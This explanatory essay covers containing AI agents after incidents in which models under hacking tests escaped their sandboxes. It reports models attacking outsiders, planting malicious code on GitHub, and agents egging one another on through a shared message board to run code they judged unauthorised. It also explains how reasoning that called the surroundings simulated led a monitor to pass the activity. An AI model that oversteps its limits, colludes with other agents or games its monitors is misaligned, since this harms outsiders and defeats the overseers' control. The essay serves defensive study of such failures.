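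But the public benefits from a test too. If the batch would reveal a dangerous ability, and knowing this is worth $5,000 to the public, cancelling it is a mistake. Strict liability for harm after release would partly correct this, since a lab that skipped its tests could expect to pay more later. Strict liability wouldn't help outside testers such as AISI, who would bear the risk of a test without earning anything from the model.

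Strict liability may also discourage labs from looking for accidents. Anthropic found four incidents by searching hundreds of millions of old transcripts, and a lab that expected to pay for every incident it found would have less reason to search. One remedy is to lower fines for labs that report promptly while still compensating victims. Similarly, the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days.

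The case for strict liability seems strongest when a lab tests a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off, because the lab chooses a dangerous activity and strangers have no say. It is weaker for an AI agent used by a bookkeeper, who decides what to connect it to and can prevent many accidents more cheaply than the developer. Neither strict liability nor negligence is enough for the worst accidents. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay only 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful.

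## What makes accidental release less likely?

The most effective precaution is probably to cut a dangerous test off from the internet and then check that it is cut off. This works even if everyone is wrong about what the model will do. Other precautions matter mainly because someone will occasionally leave a connection open. Anthropic admits that before July 2026 it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

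### Before a run

AISI used to grant internet access by default in its hacking tests. Its staff now have to justify it, and AISI is building controls that allow only some connections. Anthropic is stricter with outsiders who test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. By default, their test environment may connect only to the service that runs the model. A tester who needs more access has to work out with Anthropic whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of bounds.

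Keeping a model off the internet during tests helps when people don't know how it will behave, because they don't have to predict what it would do online. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is hard to dispute, since the models reached every victim over the internet. However, isolation also makes a test less realistic.

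Isolation can fail if a setting is wrong, so somebody has to test it from inside the sandbox. Trying to load a web page catches the simplest mistakes. To catch the rest, Anthropic asks testers to have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it finds one. They should do this without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox.

Wrong settings don't seem to be rare. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside the sandbox. A sandbox that passes a check can also fail it later. Green quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who describes thousands of researchers adding tools and changing test environments, and any change can undo an assumption that the security depended on. The check therefore needs repeating, which is difficult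 for a contractor with two or three days to finish thousands of runs.

Writing down which systems are in scope takes only a few minutes. Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and to phrase these limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, whereas the claim is then false and may mislead the model.

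A written scope also helps the people involved notice when they disagree. The company Irregular plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers. Doing so earlier might have exposed the misunderstanding about internet access. But instructions are an unreliable barrier. A forceful note stopped Opus 4.7 in every rerun, while a reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within three steps.

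Both AISI and Anthropic now call for checking that each task can be solved. OpenAI's message board is good evidence for this, since nearly all the tasks discussed there were ones its models had never solved. In a related experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed practice environments, in which models had cheated or could have. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did so. The experiment was about tasks that reward cheating, so it supports repairing broken tasks in general more than removing impossible ones.

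Checking tasks takes a lot of work. In April, before any of this became public, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Tasks that no model has solved are the ones that would reveal a new ability, so it is better to confirm that a person can solve them than to save effort by deleting them all. It is also better to give the model a working way to give up, in case reviewers miss some impossible tasks.

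Rechecking invented names takes less effort, and Irregular now recommends doing it before each run. This would have protected the company whose name matched an invented one, but not the firms that downloaded Mythos 5's package. Testers could avoid the problem altogether by using address endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register, but a model would probably recognise them as fake.

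### While the model is running

Least privilege (giving each system only the access it needs) limits the damage when an earlier check has failed. OpenAI is rebuilding its research network so that a break-in at one service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless somebody allows it.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it may do there. In its example, a gym's agent was restricted in which service it could call, but not in whose reservation it could act on. The bookkeeper's agent might need to reach the bank, but it could be allowed to pay only known suppliers, and only up to $500.

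Narrow access makes an agent less useful, so people tend to widen it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine because it makes developers more productive. It also says that better training has made failures less likely, while wider access has increased the damage a failure could do. If the chance of a failure falls to a tenth but the damage grows twentyfold, the expected harm doubles.

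Live monitoring helps when nobody would otherwise know what is happening in a run. Anthropic has built a monitor that looks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

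The main drawback of monitoring is false alarms. Suppose a test has 10,000 runs, one of which includes an attack on an outsider, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. Staff would get about 100 false alarms. At ten minutes each, they would spend roughly 17 hours checking these to find the one real case. If the monitor instead ends each suspicious run, the developer loses only about 1% of its results.

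Somebody also needs the authority to stop everything else that is running. Green thinks OpenAI had no security team with clear authority over its training and evaluation runs, because its security chief's team handled products and the trouble was in research. He wants a security organisation that can overrule researchers when they demand fewer restrictions. AISI's experience gives some support for clear authority. Its evaluation team began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of the alert, and AISI ended every run within an hour, though it had far fewer runs to find than OpenAI did.

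### What Anthropic's monitors would have caught

Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had disclosed in July through several monitors, most of which it had built for other purposes.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for escapes and unexpected internet access | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Hacking filters from released models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
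| Automatic approval check from Claude Code | 66% of actions denied | 55% denied | 7% denied |
| Later review that includes the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged during the attack | Flagged, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The hacking filters did well, but they would have made the tests impossible because they triggered on the opening instructions, which described an attack, before the model had done anything. The automatic approval check would have stopped two of the three incidents. Anthropic thinks it did badly on the third because that run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the check was set up to allow.

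The review that included the model's reasoning would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the worst. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor classed the activity as permitted for that reason. The monitor flagged 1% of the actions when the reasoning was included, and about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results.

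Removing the reasoning doesn't always work, though. With the internal research model, the actions and results raised no alarm. Only the model's own remarks about harm did, and a monitor that doesn't see the reasoning can miss such remarks. Since seeing the reasoning can also lead a monitor to repeat the model's mistakes, it seems sensible to review each record with and without it and investigate if either review raises an alarm.

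The new live monitor probably did better because detecting that a supposedly offline machine is online is easier than judging whether an attack is harmful. But the result is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic built the monitor after the incidents, when it knew what to look for, and says only that the monitor catches the behaviour "reliably", without giving a figure. In a test like AISI's, where internet access is intentional, half of what the monitor is designed to detect would be normal.

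### After the run

Reviewing old records can uncover a past attack in time to prevent the next one and warn the victim to change its passwords. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 5% sample would have a 95% chance of missing any single bad run. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations too.

AI models do most of this reading. The US standards agency NIST found that they did best when given concrete examples of the behaviour it was looking for and of behaviour it wasn't. It expects evaluators to keep combining AI review with manual inspection. Examples help least with behaviour nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to have people read some records at random.

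AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing site where its agents had been active, before it published its report. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved. The cleanup mattered because later agents had already found and reused accounts left by an earlier one. Irregular wants labs to agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident, so that they don't have to negotiate while a victim waits.

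In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten practices, from preparation to public disclosure. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting, the step OpenAI got wrong when it resumed its hacking tests in July. The agencies' definition of an incident includes actions that break an implicit limit, so it would cover agents that deceive strangers even if no prompt had forbidden deception. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the guidance is the government's most detailed advice on securing hacking tests. It is voluntary, and the legal duties to report incidents are patchy.

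### Can a sealed test still measure the danger?

Testing a model without internet access may understate what it could do for a real attacker. Green adds that a sealed environment makes it obvious to the model that it is being tested. But testing with internet access can harm people who never agreed to take part.

Testers can reduce this conflict by asking what they need the internet for. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, many of which it could have supplied in advance. A list of approved websites offers limited protection, because almost any such list would include GitHub, where Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code. A read-only copy of GitHub would be safer. Testers need to monitor even narrow connections, since OpenAI's agents abused a software service that existed only to let them install packages.

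Testers can also use the live internet in fewer runs. Suppose a model shows a dangerous ability in 5% of the runs where it has internet access, and attacks an outsider in 0.1% of them. If the runs are independent, the chances look like this:

| Runs with live internet | Chance of seeing the ability | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

If testers run a model 1,000 times, they learn very little from the last 950 runs, which account for most of the danger. They could do those runs offline and have somebody watch the other 50. This works less well for rare abilities. If the model shows an ability only once in 1,000 runs, 50 runs have just a 5% chance of revealing it, and the testers have to decide whether finding it is worth the risk to strangers.

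### Separate sandboxes with a shared door

Green agrees with the security professionals that the labs haven't contained their models properly, so nobody can yet tell how much of the problem comes from the models and how much from bad infrastructure. But he doubts that better sandboxes would be enough, because a useful agent needs information from outside. He compares a sandbox to a prison with perfect walls and an open front gate. The walls force all traffic through the gate, but somebody still has to inspect it. There is too much traffic for people to read, so another model has to inspect it, probably a cheaper and less capable one, and the developer has to trust that model.

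Isolating agents one by one also fails if they can communicate through a shared service. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they could influence one another through the message board on their shared software service. One agent had reasoned that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

A developer who tests each sandbox separately could miss agents influencing each other through a shared service. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, which makes about 720,000 pairs that could influence each other. Giving each agent its own copy of the service, or a read-only version, would remove that route but would take more computing and upkeep. Anthropic has retired some of its shared internal services as part of a wider security effort.

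Green worries more about agents in ordinary use, which share email, chat channels and documents. Somebody could plant a harmful instruction that passes from one person's agent to another's while every agent stays inside its sandbox. Giving each agent separate copies of these can't solve the problem, because email is useless if nobody else can write to you. OpenAI's researchers have shown that instructions can spread between models, but Green hadn't seen it happen outside research, so his argument about personal agents is a forecast.

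### What the reforms have cost

After the break-in, OpenAI announced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". The Stack reported that the company then paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its main safety rules. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of tests by outsiders, handles passwords for them and decides when to stop them.

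Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters. Some of its riskier training environments were still off at the end of August. The company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a broader security drive that began in April.

Irregular promised a white paper on running these tests safely, and OpenAI agreed to contribute, but the paper doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026. That is unfortunate, because a contractor that works for several labs can spread good procedures among them as easily as bad ones.

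It is too early to tell how well the reforms work. In September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent reached an outside chatbot, so its new barriers still had a gap. The pause was still an improvement on May, when training continued after a team noticed agents getting online against the rules.

### Safer defaults for users

Few users will test a sandbox or read a transcript, so an agent's default settings matter a great deal. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents generally run with all of the user's own permissions. According to Sophos, users have to turn on the sandbox themselves in OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, so anyone who accepts the default settings runs it without one.

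Warnings rely on people's attention, which fades after dozens of prompts. A default keeps working when the user is tired or in another room. The accidents described earlier suggest several that would help:

- The sandbox is on, and the agent can see only the folder it is working in.
- New connections can read but not send, pay or delete.
- Test data and live data are separate, and backups are somewhere the agent can't reach.
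- Passwords stay outside the agent's environment.

Meta's personal agent, Muse, shows that a consumer product can include some of these protections from the start. It runs in a container and keeps passwords away from the model, and a separate program applies fixed rules to allow or block actions. Green admires the design but still expects harmful messages to get through, because the hard part is deciding which requests to allow.

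Safe defaults also have drawbacks. People will switch off a sandbox that blocks their work, and a read-only email agent can't send an invoice. The best defaults therefore interfere very little until something goes wrong. If a hosting company keeps deleted databases for 30 days, for example, customers hardly notice, but they can easily undo a nine-second mistake like the one at PocketOS.
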